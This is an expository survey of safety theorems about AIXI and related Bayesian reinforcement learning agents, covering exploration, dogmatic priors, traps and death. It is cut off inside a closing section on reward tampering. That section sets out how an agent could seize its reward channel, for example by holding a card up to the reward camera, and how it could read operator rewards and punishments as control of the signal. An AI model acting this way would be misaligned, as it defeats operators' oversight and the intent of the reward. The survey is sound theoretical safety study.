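# Safety proofs for idealised Bayesian reinforcement learning agents, and whether they carry over to approximations

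## The idealised agent and the guarantees that can be proved about it

AIXI is a mathematical description of a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can in an unknown world. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 and set out the full theory in a 2005 book. AIXI predicts with Bayes' rule, starting from a prior that covers every environment a computer could simulate, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward under those predictions.

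No computer can carry out this calculation exactly. People study AIXI anyway, mostly because it is completely specified, so questions about its behaviour can become theorems. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, imagined putting AIXI in a humanoid robot and listed what one would want to know first, such as whether it would hack its own reward system or threaten its teacher to get more reward. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, recommends reading AIXI as a description of strong AI that leaves out the details of learning and computation, and warns against treating it as a blueprint. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, in *From AGI to ASI*, compare it to thermodynamics, which does not explain how to build a combustion engine. They also grant that other ideas have driven most of modern AI. The theorems therefore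 raise the question of whether a guarantee about the idealised agent still holds, perhaps in weaker form, for a computable approximation.

### Histories, environments and value

At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The observation and reward together form a percept, $e_t=(o_t,r_t)$. The history $h_{<t}$ is the sequence of all actions and percepts before step $t$. For a robot, the actions might be motor commands and the observations camera images, with a human supervisor supplying the reward.

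A policy $\pi(a_t\mid h_{<t})$ gives the probability of each next action after any history. An environment $\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$ gives the probability of each next percept after any history and action. The true environment is $\mu$.

Most reinforcement learning theory assumes that the latest observation contains everything relevant about the past, and often also that the agent can recover from any mistake. Hutter's setting assumes neither. It therefore allows traps, which are situations from which the agent can never regain its earlier prospects, such as when a robot falls off a cliff and breaks. The setting does make the simplifying assumption that the agent is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts. This is accurate for a chess program, but not for a robot whose computer is a physical part of the world.

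An infinite sum of rewards may diverge, so the agent gives the reward at step $t$ a weight $\gamma_t\ge 0$, with weights that have a finite sum. The value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ after history $h_{<t}$ is

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k\,\Big|\,h_{<t}\Big],\qquad \Gamma_t=\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k .$$

Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps values between 0 and 1 at every step. The usual choice is geometric discounting, $\gamma_t=\gamma^t$ for a constant $\gamma$ below 1. With $\gamma=0.99$, the next 459 steps carry 99 per cent of the weight, so later rewards have little effect on the agent's plans. The optimal value $V^*_\nu(h_{<t})$ is the highest value any policy can achieve from that history onwards.

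### From Bayes' rule to AIXI

An agent that already knew $\mu$ would only have to plan, by finding a policy that attains $V^*_\mu$. The literature calls this informed agent AIMU. An agent ignorant of $\mu$ needs a stand-in, and the Bayesian one is an average. Take a countable class $\mathcal{M}$ of candidate environments and give each a positive prior weight $w(\nu)$. The Bayes mixture is

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\mid a_{1:t})=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{1:t}\mid a_{1:t}),$$

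where $\nu(e_{1:t}\mid a_{1:t})$ is the probability of the whole run of percepts, given the actions. After each percept the agent multiplies every candidate's weight by the probability which that candidate gave to the percept, then divides by the mixture's own probability for it:

$$w(\nu\mid h_{1:t})=w(\nu\mid h_{<t})\,\frac{\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)}{\xi(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)} .$$

A policy's value in the mixture is the average of its values in the candidates, using the current weights. A Bayes-optimal agent follows a policy that maximises this average.

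A toy case with two buttons and three candidate environments shows the update at work. Each press pays a reward of 1 or nothing.

| Environment | Button A pays with probability | Button B pays with probability | Prior weight | Weight if A pays nothing | Weight if A pays 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\nu_1$ | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2/7 | 2/3 |
| $\nu_2$ | 3/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/7 | 1/3 |
| $\nu_3$ | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 4/7 | 0 |

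Let $\gamma$ be close to zero, so that the next reward almost entirely determines the agent's choice. Under the prior weights, A pays with probability 9/16 and B with probability 1/2, so the agent presses A. Suppose A does not pay. The probability of this outcome under the mixture was $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14+\tfrac14\cdot 1=\tfrac{7}{16}$, so the weight of $\nu_3$ rises from 1/4 to $\tfrac14\div\tfrac{7}{16}=\tfrac47$. Under the updated weights, A pays with probability 9/28, about 0.32, and B still pays with probability 1/2, so the agent switches to B. If $\nu_2$ is the true environment, AIMU presses B from the start and receives a reward every time.

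AIXI is the same construction with a particular class and a particular prior. The class contains every computable environment. The weights come from Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction in the 1960s:

$$w(\nu)=2^{-K(\nu)},$$

where $K(\nu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $\nu$. Each additional bit halves the weight. (The three weights in the table are what this rule gives to programs of 1, 2 and 2 bits.) Simple environments start with an advantage, but no computable environment starts at zero. Program length depends on the programming language, or strictly on the choice of universal Turing machine. Changing the machine shifts every $K$ by at most a constant, though the constant can be large.

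Strictly, the class also contains semimeasures, whose probabilities for the next percept may sum to less than one. The shortfall is the probability that no further percept arrives. Semimeasures are included because some programs stop producing output, and no algorithm can separate those programs from the rest.

Hutter also gives the agent in a single line, for a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps without discounting:

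$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)} .$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over all programs $q$ that output a given sequence of observations and rewards when run on the universal machine $U$ with the agent's actions as input. Each program is weighted by $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length. The sum excludes programs that contradict the past, which is how AIXI learns. The bracket contains the reward still to come. The alternating sums and maxima work backwards from the end of the agent's lifetime, averaging over possible observations and rewards and choosing the best action at each of the agent's turns. This definition is equivalent to the one that uses a mixture over environments, although it looks different.

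### What the agent provably learns

Nearly every positive theorem about such agents assumes realisability, meaning that the true environment $\mu$ is in the class, with $w(\mu)>0$. Game theorists call a closely related condition a grain of truth. For AIXI, realisability means that the world is computable, which is not true of a world that contains AIXI itself.

Granted realisability, the central result is on-policy convergence. For any policy $\pi$ that the agent actually follows,

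$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\to 0\quad\text{with probability one.}$$

The agent's estimate of how well it will do becomes correct. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that this kind of convergence doesn't require assuming that the future resembles the past.

The proof starts from one inequality. Since $\xi$ is a sum of non-negative terms and one of them is $w(\mu)\mu$, the mixture never gives a run of percepts less than $w(\mu)$ times its true probability. Write $\mu^\pi$ and $\xi^\pi$ for the distributions over histories when policy $\pi$ acts in $\mu$ and in $\xi$. The KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another, then satisfies

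$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu^{\pi},\xi^{\pi})=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\Big[\ln\frac{\mu^{\pi}(h)}{\xi^{\pi}(h)}\Big]\le\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}$$

for histories of any length. The divergence over a whole history is the expected sum of the divergences at single steps. So the agent has a fixed budget of prediction error for its entire life, and under the universal prior the budget is $K(\mu)\ln 2$.

If the shortest program for $\mu$ is 1,000 bits long, the budget is about 693. Pinsker's inequality then implies that, in expectation, the agent misjudges the probability of some next percept by more than 0.1 on at most about 35,000 steps, however long it runs. In a deterministic world, errors are limited because each time the agent's best guess about the next percept is wrong, the percept refutes hypotheses that held at least half of the remaining weight. This can happen at most $K(\mu)$ times without refuting $\mu$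 itself.

The bound limits the total error but not when errors occur, so they may fall on the steps where they do the most damage. Leike notes that, even on a deterministic sequence, confidence in the correct next symbol approaches certainty more slowly than any computable function. A short program can describe a world that behaves normally until step $10^{100}$ and then changes, so the agent can never quite rule it out.

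The more serious gap concerns actions the agent does not take. In the button example, if the first press of A pays 1, $\nu_3$ is ruled out. The two remaining environments make the same predictions about A, so their weights stay at 2/3 and 1/3 however often the agent presses it. Under the mixture, A pays with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/2, so the short-sighted agent presses A forever. If $\nu_2$ is the true environment, the agent predicts A correctly, and on-policy convergence holds, but it never finds out that B pays every time. A more patient agent, with $\gamma$ above 0.8, would try B at this point, because the chance of a permanent improvement outweighs the likely immediate loss. That calculation is specific to this toy problem, though, and the convergence theorem itself implies nothing about B.

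### Forms a guarantee can take

By construction, no other agent achieves a higher expected reward than AIXI when the average is taken over all computable environments with the universal weights. Genewein and colleagues specify that AIXI is optimal in this sense, and another agent may do better in any particular environment. Pareto optimality does not depend on the weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in one. Leike proves that every policy is Pareto optimal when the class includes all computable environments, so the property does not distinguish AIXI from any other policy. The proof relies on the fact that, for any two policies, there is an environment that rewards the first and punishes the second at the point where their actions differ.

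Guarantees that refer to the true environment are harder to get. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) traces the difficulty to the generality of the setting, where the usual simplifying assumptions are unavailable. The strongest property that survives in Leike's survey of the options is a limit guarantee called asymptotic optimality:

$$V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\to 0 .$$

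Some agents have this property. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proves a version of it for an agent that predicts its future returns directly instead of modelling the environment. In this version, the gap is eventually within a chosen $\varepsilon$. The proof again assumes a grain of truth.

A guarantee that holds only in the limit can do little for safety. Suppose an agent faces two doors, one leading to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever, and has no information about which is which. If it opens the wrong one, every policy earns nothing from then on, so the best achievable value and the agent's own value are both 0. The agent then counts as asymptotically optimal from its second step, because the definition compares it with the best that is still possible *after its own history* and ignores whatever it has already ruined. *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*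 (Catt, 2022) shows that this is more than a quirk of the definition, because an asymptotically optimal agent will eventually be incapacitated.

Regret would include the damage, since it measures the total reward lost against the best policy from the first step. But traps make it impossible to guarantee, for the general class, that regret grows more slowly than time, as it must for the average loss to vanish. The two-door world has two versions, one with the good door on the left and one with it on the right, and no policy can have a better than even chance of choosing correctly in both. In at least one version, therefore, the expected regret grows in proportion to time.

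A guarantee can also hold with high probability. In the form common in learning theory, the agent is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal at all times after some step $t_0$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. That is an improvement on a bare limit, because $t_0$ is a definite number, but anything may happen before it. (Leike doubts that concrete results of this type exist for very large classes anyway.) A safety argument would rather have a statement about the whole lifetime. If $B_t$ is the event that something unacceptable happens at step $t$, the aim is

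$$\mu^{\pi}\big[\,B_t\text{ happens for some }t\,\big]\le\delta .$$

The word "some" matters because small risks at each step accumulate. If an agent has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster at each step, its chance of getting through 10,000 steps without one is about 1 in 22,000.

The two doors also rule out a lifetime guarantee, at least for an agent that has only its own experience to learn from. Such an agent needs another source of information, such as a mentor, a human or trusted policy that can choose an action in the agent's place. A mentor who knows which door is good can open it. The benchmark then changes from the best conceivable policy to the mentor's, and the theorem bounds how far the agent's value can fall below what the mentor would have achieved. Catt describes an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to the mentor, asks for advice less often over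 time, and eventually learns to outperform the mentor. In exchange, Mentee gives up asymptotic optimality. Its guarantee is weak if the mentor is careless about which doors to open, and the claim that it eventually outperforms the mentor is another result about the limit.

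## Theorems on how the unmodified agent learns, explores and treats its own death

AIXI has no mentor and no separate rule for exploring. It tries something new only when doing so has a higher expected reward, under the mixture $\xi$, than the best familiar action. Hutter conjectured that this would be enough for AIXI's value to approach the best achievable value, at least on average over time, in every computable environment. Laurent Orseau refuted the conjecture in 2010. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) reports that he proved no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior over this class has the property, because the agent eventually stops exploring. Lattimore and Hutter find this somewhat surprising, since people usually regard Bayesian agents as a principled solution to the trade-off between exploring and exploiting.

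### Why a Bayesian agent stops exploring

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example small enough to work by hand. Button A pays 1/2 on every press. Button B pays nothing before some unknown step $i$ and pays 1 from then on. The prior gives weight 1/2 to the hypothesis that B never starts paying, and weight $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$ to the hypothesis that it starts at step $i$, which is 1/4 for step 0 and 1/12 for step 1. The discount factor is 0.9.

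At step 0, B is a good bet. With probability 1/4 it pays 1 forever, and otherwise the agent loses a single reward and goes back to A:

$$0.25\cdot 1+0.75\cdot 0.9\cdot 0.5=0.5875>0.5 .$$

Now suppose the agent presses B at step 100 and gets nothing. The failure eliminates every starting step up to 100, and the hypothesis that B never pays now has 102/103 of the weight. If that hypothesis is right, another press brings the agent's value down to 0.45. If it is wrong, the agent still can't earn more than 1 per step. So trying again is worth at most

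$$\tfrac{102}{103}\cdot 0.45+\tfrac{1}{103}\cdot 1\approx 0.455<0.5,$$

and the agent never presses B again. (The same bound already applies after a failure at step 9, so the agent makes at most ten unsuccessful presses in its life.) If B in fact starts paying at step 1,000, the agent earns half of what it could have earned, forever.

The agent stops exploring even though it calculates correctly. Genewein and colleagues describe this as natural, because AIXI explores only for reward and doesn't value novelty in itself. *AIXIjs* (2017), which accompanies a software demonstration of these agents, explains that the agent eventually settles for its current policy because it expects further exploration to lose more reward than it gains. But this expectation comes from the prior, and it can be wildly wrong without any experience correcting it.

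### The dogmatic prior

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how badly a prior can mislead the agent. The construction starts with any computable policy $\pi$, such as a mediocre one that gets a reward of 0.2 per step. An environment $\nu$ behaves exactly as the mixture $\xi$ predicts for as long as the agent follows $\pi$, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation, an outcome the paper calls hell. The new prior puts 90 per cent of its weight on $\nu$ and 10 per cent on $\xi$.

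Deviating from $\pi$ is worth 0 with 90 per cent probability and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most 0.1. Following $\pi$ is worth 0.2, so the agent follows $\pi$. While it does so, $\nu$ and $\xi$ assign the same probability to everything it sees, so Bayes' rule leaves the weights at 90 and 10 per cent. The threat of hell may be false, and a different policy might earn 1 per step, but the agent never deviates from $\pi$ and so never gets the evidence that would show this.

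The general theorem replaces the numbers by a parameter $\varepsilon>0$. The weights are $\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}$ for $\nu$ and $\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$ for $\xi$. Write $\xi'$ for the new mixture, and let $h$ be any history in which the agent has followed $\pi$ so far and expects more than $\varepsilon$ from continuing. Then

$$V^{*}_{\xi'}(h,\text{deviate})\le\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}<\varepsilon<V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)\le V^{*}_{\xi'}(h,\text{follow }\pi).$$

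Setting $\varepsilon=1/9$ gives the 90 per cent case. The agent abandons $\pi$ only when it expects so little reward from following it that it has almost nothing to lose. Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior because the threat of hell makes AIXI treat $\pi$ as dogma, whichever policy $\pi$ is.

This prior is still universal. Every computable environment keeps at least a tenth of its former weight, so realisability and on-policy convergence still hold. Dividing the weight of $\mu$ by ten adds only $\ln 10\approx 2.3$ to the bound on the agent's lifetime prediction error, which was about 693 for a world with a 1,000-bit program. The agent therefore predicts almost as well as before, even though the change to its prior determines every action it takes.

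In pure prediction, changing the universal Turing machine adds at most a constant number of errors. Leike and Hutter prove that no such bound holds for AIXI. Suppose the task is to predict bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct prediction, and the policy $\pi$ gets every third bit right. AIXI with the dogmatic prior for $\pi$ earns an average of 1/3 per step, while guessing by coin toss would earn 1/2 on average.

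Two exceptions are known. An agent that cares only about the next reward succeeds at sequence prediction whatever its prior, because no threat about later rewards can deter it. The second exception restricts the hypotheses to finite-state worlds in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. Such a class contains no hell, and if the agent also plans further and further ahead as it ages, its value approaches the optimum.

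### What is left of AIXI's optimality

Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its value under the universal mixture. By definition, AIXI has the highest possible score if it uses the same mixture as the measure. Leike and Hutter show that an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum under another universal prior. They also show that any computable policy, including one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum under some universal prior.

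Even an AIXI with a sensible prior does badly when judged by some other universal prior. For any AIXI, some universal prior puts nearly all its weight on an environment where that agent's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. Since Pareto optimality is trivial, Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI has no optimality property that is both non-trivial and independent of the choice of universal Turing machine.

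They also construct an "indifference" prior for an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps. Their machine reads the first $m$ bits of each program as a key and uses it to scramble the agent's actions. All keys are equally likely, so under this prior the agent's actions don't affect what it expects to see during its lifetime. Every policy is then optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

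Leike and Hutter call such priors unnatural, but it is hard to find a principle that excludes them. Requiring that the chosen machine and some reference machine can simulate each other using short programs would still allow a dogmatic machine if the policy $\pi$ is simple. With $\varepsilon=1/9$, the dogmatic machine needs only 4 extra bits to simulate the reference machine. The number of extra bits the reference machine needs to simulate the dogmatic one grows with the length of a program for $\pi$, which is small for a simple policy. The requirement also depends on the choice of reference machine, which is just as arbitrary. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by the length of the programs they need to simulate one another, but the stationary distribution that his method requires doesn't exist.

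The theorem shows that a universal prior, one that gives positive weight to every computable environment, does not by itself guarantee anything about the agent's behaviour. It does not estimate how dogmatic a prior built from an ordinary programming language would be, and that question is open. A proof about AIXI that leaves the universal machine unspecified must therefore also hold for machines that produce dogmatic priors.

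### Agents that never stop exploring

An agent can overcome its prior by exploring more than a Bayes-optimal agent would. Whether its value then converges to the best achievable value depends on how strict a definition of convergence is used. *Strong* asymptotic optimality requires the gap $V^*_\mu-V^\pi_\mu$ to go to zero with probability one. *Weak* asymptotic optimality requires only that the gap's average over time goes to zero, so the agent may make infinitely many bad mistakes as long as they become rare. Optimality *in mean* requires the expected gap at step $t$ to go to zero as $t$ grows.

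Lattimore and Hutter prove that the strong version is impossible for deterministic policies under any computable discounting. Suppose the action "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives nothing. A strongly optimal policy must eventually stop making long unbroken runs of down, because its value would drop noticeably below 1/2 during each one. Now suppose a second environment is identical except that, after that point, a long run of down makes every further down give a reward of 1. The policy has the same experiences in both environments, so it acts the same way and never makes the run. Its value stays at or below 1/2 when at least 3/4 is available.

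No computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal in every computable environment, because some computable environment contains a copy of the policy, computes the policy's next action, and gives a reward of 1 for any other action. Lattimore and Hutter construct an incomputable agent that is weakly optimal in all deterministic computable environments under geometric discounting. If the agent's planning horizon grows in proportion to its age, as with weights $\gamma_k=\frac{1}{k(k+1)}$, no deterministic policy, computable or not, is weakly optimal in all of these environments.

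Randomness can help the agent learn to act optimally. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that draws one environment at random according to its current weights, acts optimally for that environment over one planning horizon, and then draws again. The weight of the true environment never tends to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it and keeps learning what the best policy yields. If a false hypothesis predicts more reward, the agent eventually draws it, acts on it and finds that the prediction was wrong. Leike and colleagues prove optimality in mean for any countable class that contains the true environment.

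This agent is not strongly asymptotically optimal. It follows each hypothesis it draws for a whole horizon, so halfway through a bad experiment its value is clearly below the optimum, and it never stops running such experiments for good. This left open whether any agent could be strongly asymptotically optimal in general environments. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) showed that one can, with an agent called Inq whose probability of exploring tends to zero as less remains to be learned.

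| Agent | When it explores | Asymptotic optimality |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | When exploring has the higher expected reward under the prior | None |
| Thompson sampling | When the environment it has drawn calls for it | In mean, but not strong |
| BayesExp | In bursts, while the expected information gain exceeds a shrinking threshold | Weak, if the planning horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age |
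| Inq | At random, more often when it expects to learn more | Strong, if the planning horizon is bounded |

The extra exploration can lose a lot of reward for a small gain. Leike and colleagues describe a slot machine with 1,001 arms. Arm 1 pays slightly less than 1, one unknown arm among the rest pays exactly 1, and the others pay nothing. If arm 1's shortfall is small enough, a Bayes-optimal agent with a fixed discount factor always chooses arm 1. Thompson sampling tries an average of about 500 arms that pay nothing before it finds the one that pays 1.

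On the other hand, it overcomes the dogmatic prior. In the 90 per cent example, about one draw in ten comes from the hypotheses without the threat, so the agent eventually deviates from $\pi$ and discovers whether hell is real, which puts it in hell if the threat is true.

### Trying everything, including what is fatal

Leike and colleagues noted this problem, remarking that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap in case there is treasure inside. Cohen and colleagues proved a formal version of the remark. Their theorem assumes that the true environment is not a "heaven", meaning that the agent's value does not approach the maximum of 1. The assumption is needed because an agent that could count on near-maximal reward forever would have no reason to look for anything better.

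The main step is the Try Everything Lemma: a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must try every computable course of action, such as driving north for ten steps, infinitely often in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose instead that the agent takes some course of action only $n$ times in such a situation. Consider a second environment that is identical to the true one until the agent has taken that course there $n+1$ times, and then gives a reward of 1 forever. This environment is also computable, so the agent must do well in it too. But the agent's experience is the same in both environments, so it again stops after $n$ tries and misses an available value of 1 every time the situation recurs, which contradicts strong asymptotic optimality.

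If each attempt destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$, its chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which tends to zero as $n$ grows. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, this chance is below 1 per cent after 500 attempts. The theorem is more general and covers any event $E$ definable on histories. With probability one, either $E$ happens or it becomes inaccessible, meaning that no recognisable recurring situation still gives the agent a fixed chance of bringing it about. A similar result holds for weakly optimal agents.

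If $E$ is the agent's own destruction, Cohen and colleagues say that the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated. The word "incapacitated" is contestable, because an agent that had removed every means of destroying itself would also satisfy the theorem, and it might otherwise be fully capable. They reply that anything with ordinary powers in the real world would lose a great deal of capacity if it had no means of destroying itself, and they note that mental hospitals know even a pen can be enough. They concede that the label wouldn't suit a chess program. The proof doesn't depend on $E$ being the agent's own destruction, so the theorem also applies if $E$ is the death of its operator.

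The theorem sets no time limit, so it is compatible with an agent that survives for a very long time. It also depends on the agent not ruling out any computable environment in advance, including contrived ones where the thousandth jump off a cliff leads to paradise. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He sensibly never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous. Because he ruled that possibility out without testing it, he was not asymptotically optimal.

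The common assumption that every mistake is recoverable removes the problem. Leike and colleagues need a version of it to prove that Thompson sampling's average regret per step goes to zero. They assume that an agent that has behaved as badly as possible up to step $t$ can still recover nearly all of the achievable value, with a shortfall that goes to zero as $t$ grows. Cohen and colleagues think relying on such assumptions may have led the field astray on safe exploration. An algorithm that wrongly assumes Gaussian noise usually does slightly worse than it should, but one that wrongly assumes mistakes are recoverable can be destroyed by its first serious mistake.

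In a forum thread about the paper *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader asks why the lesson isn't simply to prefer Bayes-optimal agents, which may stop exploring in time. The reply is that almost every policy is Bayes-optimal under some universal prior, so one can say little about how much a Bayes-optimal agent will explore. Cohen and colleagues favour leaving exploration to a mentor.

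### Death as missing probability

Being destroyed has so far meant whatever one likes. AIXI's own definition contains a more specific notion, in the semimeasures among its hypotheses. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret a semimeasure's shortfall,

$$L_\nu(h_{<t}a_t)=1-\sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t),$$

as the probability that the agent dies at step $t$. If the probabilities of all percepts sum to 0.7 after some action, that action kills the agent with probability 0.3. Without a next percept there is no history to act on, and the interaction ends.

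The value function adds up only the rewards that arrive, so nothing is added after the agent dies. Martin and colleagues prove that, for an agent that maximises value, dying in this sense is equivalent to entering a state it can never leave, where the reward is 0 at every step. This 0 follows from how value is defined, not from a designer's choice, and it stays at 0 when the designer changes the other rewards.

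Martin and colleagues prove that AIMU, the agent that knows its environment, avoids certain immediate death when rewards are non-negative and some other action has a positive value, but takes any action that is certain to kill it when rewards are negative. For example, suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, staying alive earns 0.5 per step, and jumping off a cliff is certain death. Staying is then worth 0.5 and jumping 0, so AIMU stays. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes staying worth −0.5 but leaves jumping at 0, so AIMU jumps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, this subtraction would lower the value of every policy by the same amount and leave the agent's choice unchanged.

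"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" tentatively suggests that negative rewards could serve as a tripwire. An agent that wants to end itself would do so once it became competent enough, before it could improve itself into something dangerous. The paper adds that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, and that giving it a harmless way to die would be a serious design problem.

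The result may reveal little about self-preservation in general, because it depends on a convention for treating missing rewards. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) lists several alternatives. These include rescaling the probabilities to sum to one, which removes death from the model, and assigning the missing reward a default value, which can be as low as the worst possible reward. A designer can therefore set the agent's attitude to death explicitly. Otherwise, that attitude depends on where zero lies in the reward range.

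### Confidence from having survived

AIXI doesn't know the true risk of dying and has to estimate it, and its estimate is systematically wrong. Suppose the true environment $\mu$ kills the agent with probability 0.1 at each step. Let $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ be a safe copy, with the same percepts in the same proportions but no death. The agent starts with equal weights on the two. Each step it survives multiplies the odds on $\mu$ by 0.9, because survival was certain in the safe copy and only 90 per cent likely in $\mu$. After 50 steps the odds on $\mu$ are about 0.005, and the agent puts its chance of dying at the next step at around 1 in 2,000, although the true chance is still 1 in 10.

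Martin and colleagues prove this for AIXI in any computable environment. Its estimated probability of death on the actions it takes tends to zero, whatever the true probability. Bayes' rule is working correctly, since survival is evidence of safety. But the contrary evidence would be the agent's own death, and a dead agent doesn't update its weights. Only about 1 agent in 200 would last 50 steps in the example, but every one that did would be badly overconfident. An agent's confidence also grows faster when it has survived greater risks.

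This confidence doesn't extend to actions the agent avoids. As Martin and colleagues put it, AIXI learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal. If walking is perfectly safe and jumping off the cliff is fatal, an agent that only ever walks gets no evidence about jumping, so its original belief that the jump might kill it doesn't change.

Like the agent with a dogmatic prior, the agent at the cliff believes that one departure from its routine would be ruinous, and it cannot test that belief by following the routine. Suppose walking earns 0.2 per step. If the agent puts 90 per cent of the weight on a fatal jump, it keeps walking. That is the right choice at a real cliff, but it forgoes up to 0.8 per step forever if the jump in fact leads to paradise. If the agent instead puts 30 per cent of the weight on paradise, jumping is worth at least 0.3 by its estimate, so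 it jumps even if the cliff is real. Ebtekar and Cohen likewise conclude that AIXI's prior determines whether it avoids traps or is steered into them. An asymptotically optimal agent whose route keeps returning to the edge will eventually jump under either prior, unless it has found heaven or lost the ability to jump.

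## Why a reward maximiser would seek power and control of its reward

In the examples so far, each button or cliff gives reward by a fixed rule that the agent cannot change. In a real machine, reward has to reach the agent through something physical, such as a keypad, a cable or a camera, and an agent that can act on the world may be able to interfere with that too. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent probably would, and that this would lead it to compete with people for resources. Part of their argument follows directly from Bayes' rule, and the rest depends on six unproven assumptions.

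### Two explanations of the same rewards

The example assumes away the difficulty of judging how well the agent is doing. A device correctly displays how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be, using a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the display, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives it as its reward. In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen explains that the agent needs this number because there is no clear way to turn the sentence "make the world better" into a procedure for choosing actions. Nobody can supply a finished model of the real world either, so the agent has to learn from experience which actions raise the number.

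The agent can explain its rewards in at least two ways. Under the distal hypothesis, $\mu_{\text{dist}}$, the reward equals the number on the display, and so tracks the state of the world. Under the proximal hypothesis, $\mu_{\text{prox}}$, the reward equals whatever number the camera records. As long as nothing comes between the camera and the display, both hypotheses give the same probability to every percept, so no amount of data changes their relative weights.

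An experiment can distinguish $\mu_{\text{dist}}$ from $\mu_{\text{prox}}$. Suppose the display shows 0.6 and the agent holds a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. $\mu_{\text{dist}}$ predicts a reward of 0.6 and $\mu_{\text{prox}}$ predicts 1. The agent gets 1, because its reward comes through the camera. The designers would like the agent to believe $\mu_{\text{dist}}$, but $\mu_{\text{prox}}$ is the more accurate hypothesis.

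The operators can't correct this by sending better rewards. Cohen and colleagues point out that when the operators send a high reward to show they are satisfied, the agent may conclude that they were satisfied by sending the reward, and no observation can refute that. Punishment has the same problem, because if the operators cut the reward to 0 whenever the agent approaches the camera, the agent can conclude that the signal is what matters and that the operators currently control it.

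Whether the agent tries the card depends on what it stands to gain. Suppose it earns 0.6 per step, the test costs it one whole step's reward, and it gives weight $p$ to $\mu_{\text{prox}}$ and the rest to $\mu_{\text{dist}}$. If $\mu_{\text{prox}}$ is right, the agent can collect 1 per step from then on. Otherwise it goes back to 0.6. With a discount factor of 0.99, the test is worth making if

$$0.99\,[\,p\cdot 1+(1-p)\cdot 0.6\,]>0.6,$$

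which holds once $p$ exceeds about 0.015. At a discount factor of 0.9, $p$ must exceed 1/6. At 0.5 the agent never makes the test, even if it is certain of $\mu_{\text{prox}}$, because it cares too little about later rewards to give up the next one.

### The six assumptions

The calculation assumes that the agent thinks of $\mu_{\text{prox}}$, gives it some weight, and can run the test without giving up much reward. These are among the six assumptions the whole argument depends on.

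| Assumption | A case where it would fail |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent generates hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do | An agent that collects high rewards without ever modelling where they come from |
| 2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts accordingly | A pessimistic agent, which gives decisive weight to bad outcomes it cannot yet rule out |
| 3. Its prior is not heavily biased against $\mu_{\text{prox}}$ | An agent that has only ever seen chess positions, for which "the world is a chessboard" is far simpler than a theory about a computer that records wins |
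| 4. Under both hypotheses, an experiment to separate them costs little | An agent with a short planning horizon, or one that has stopped learning |
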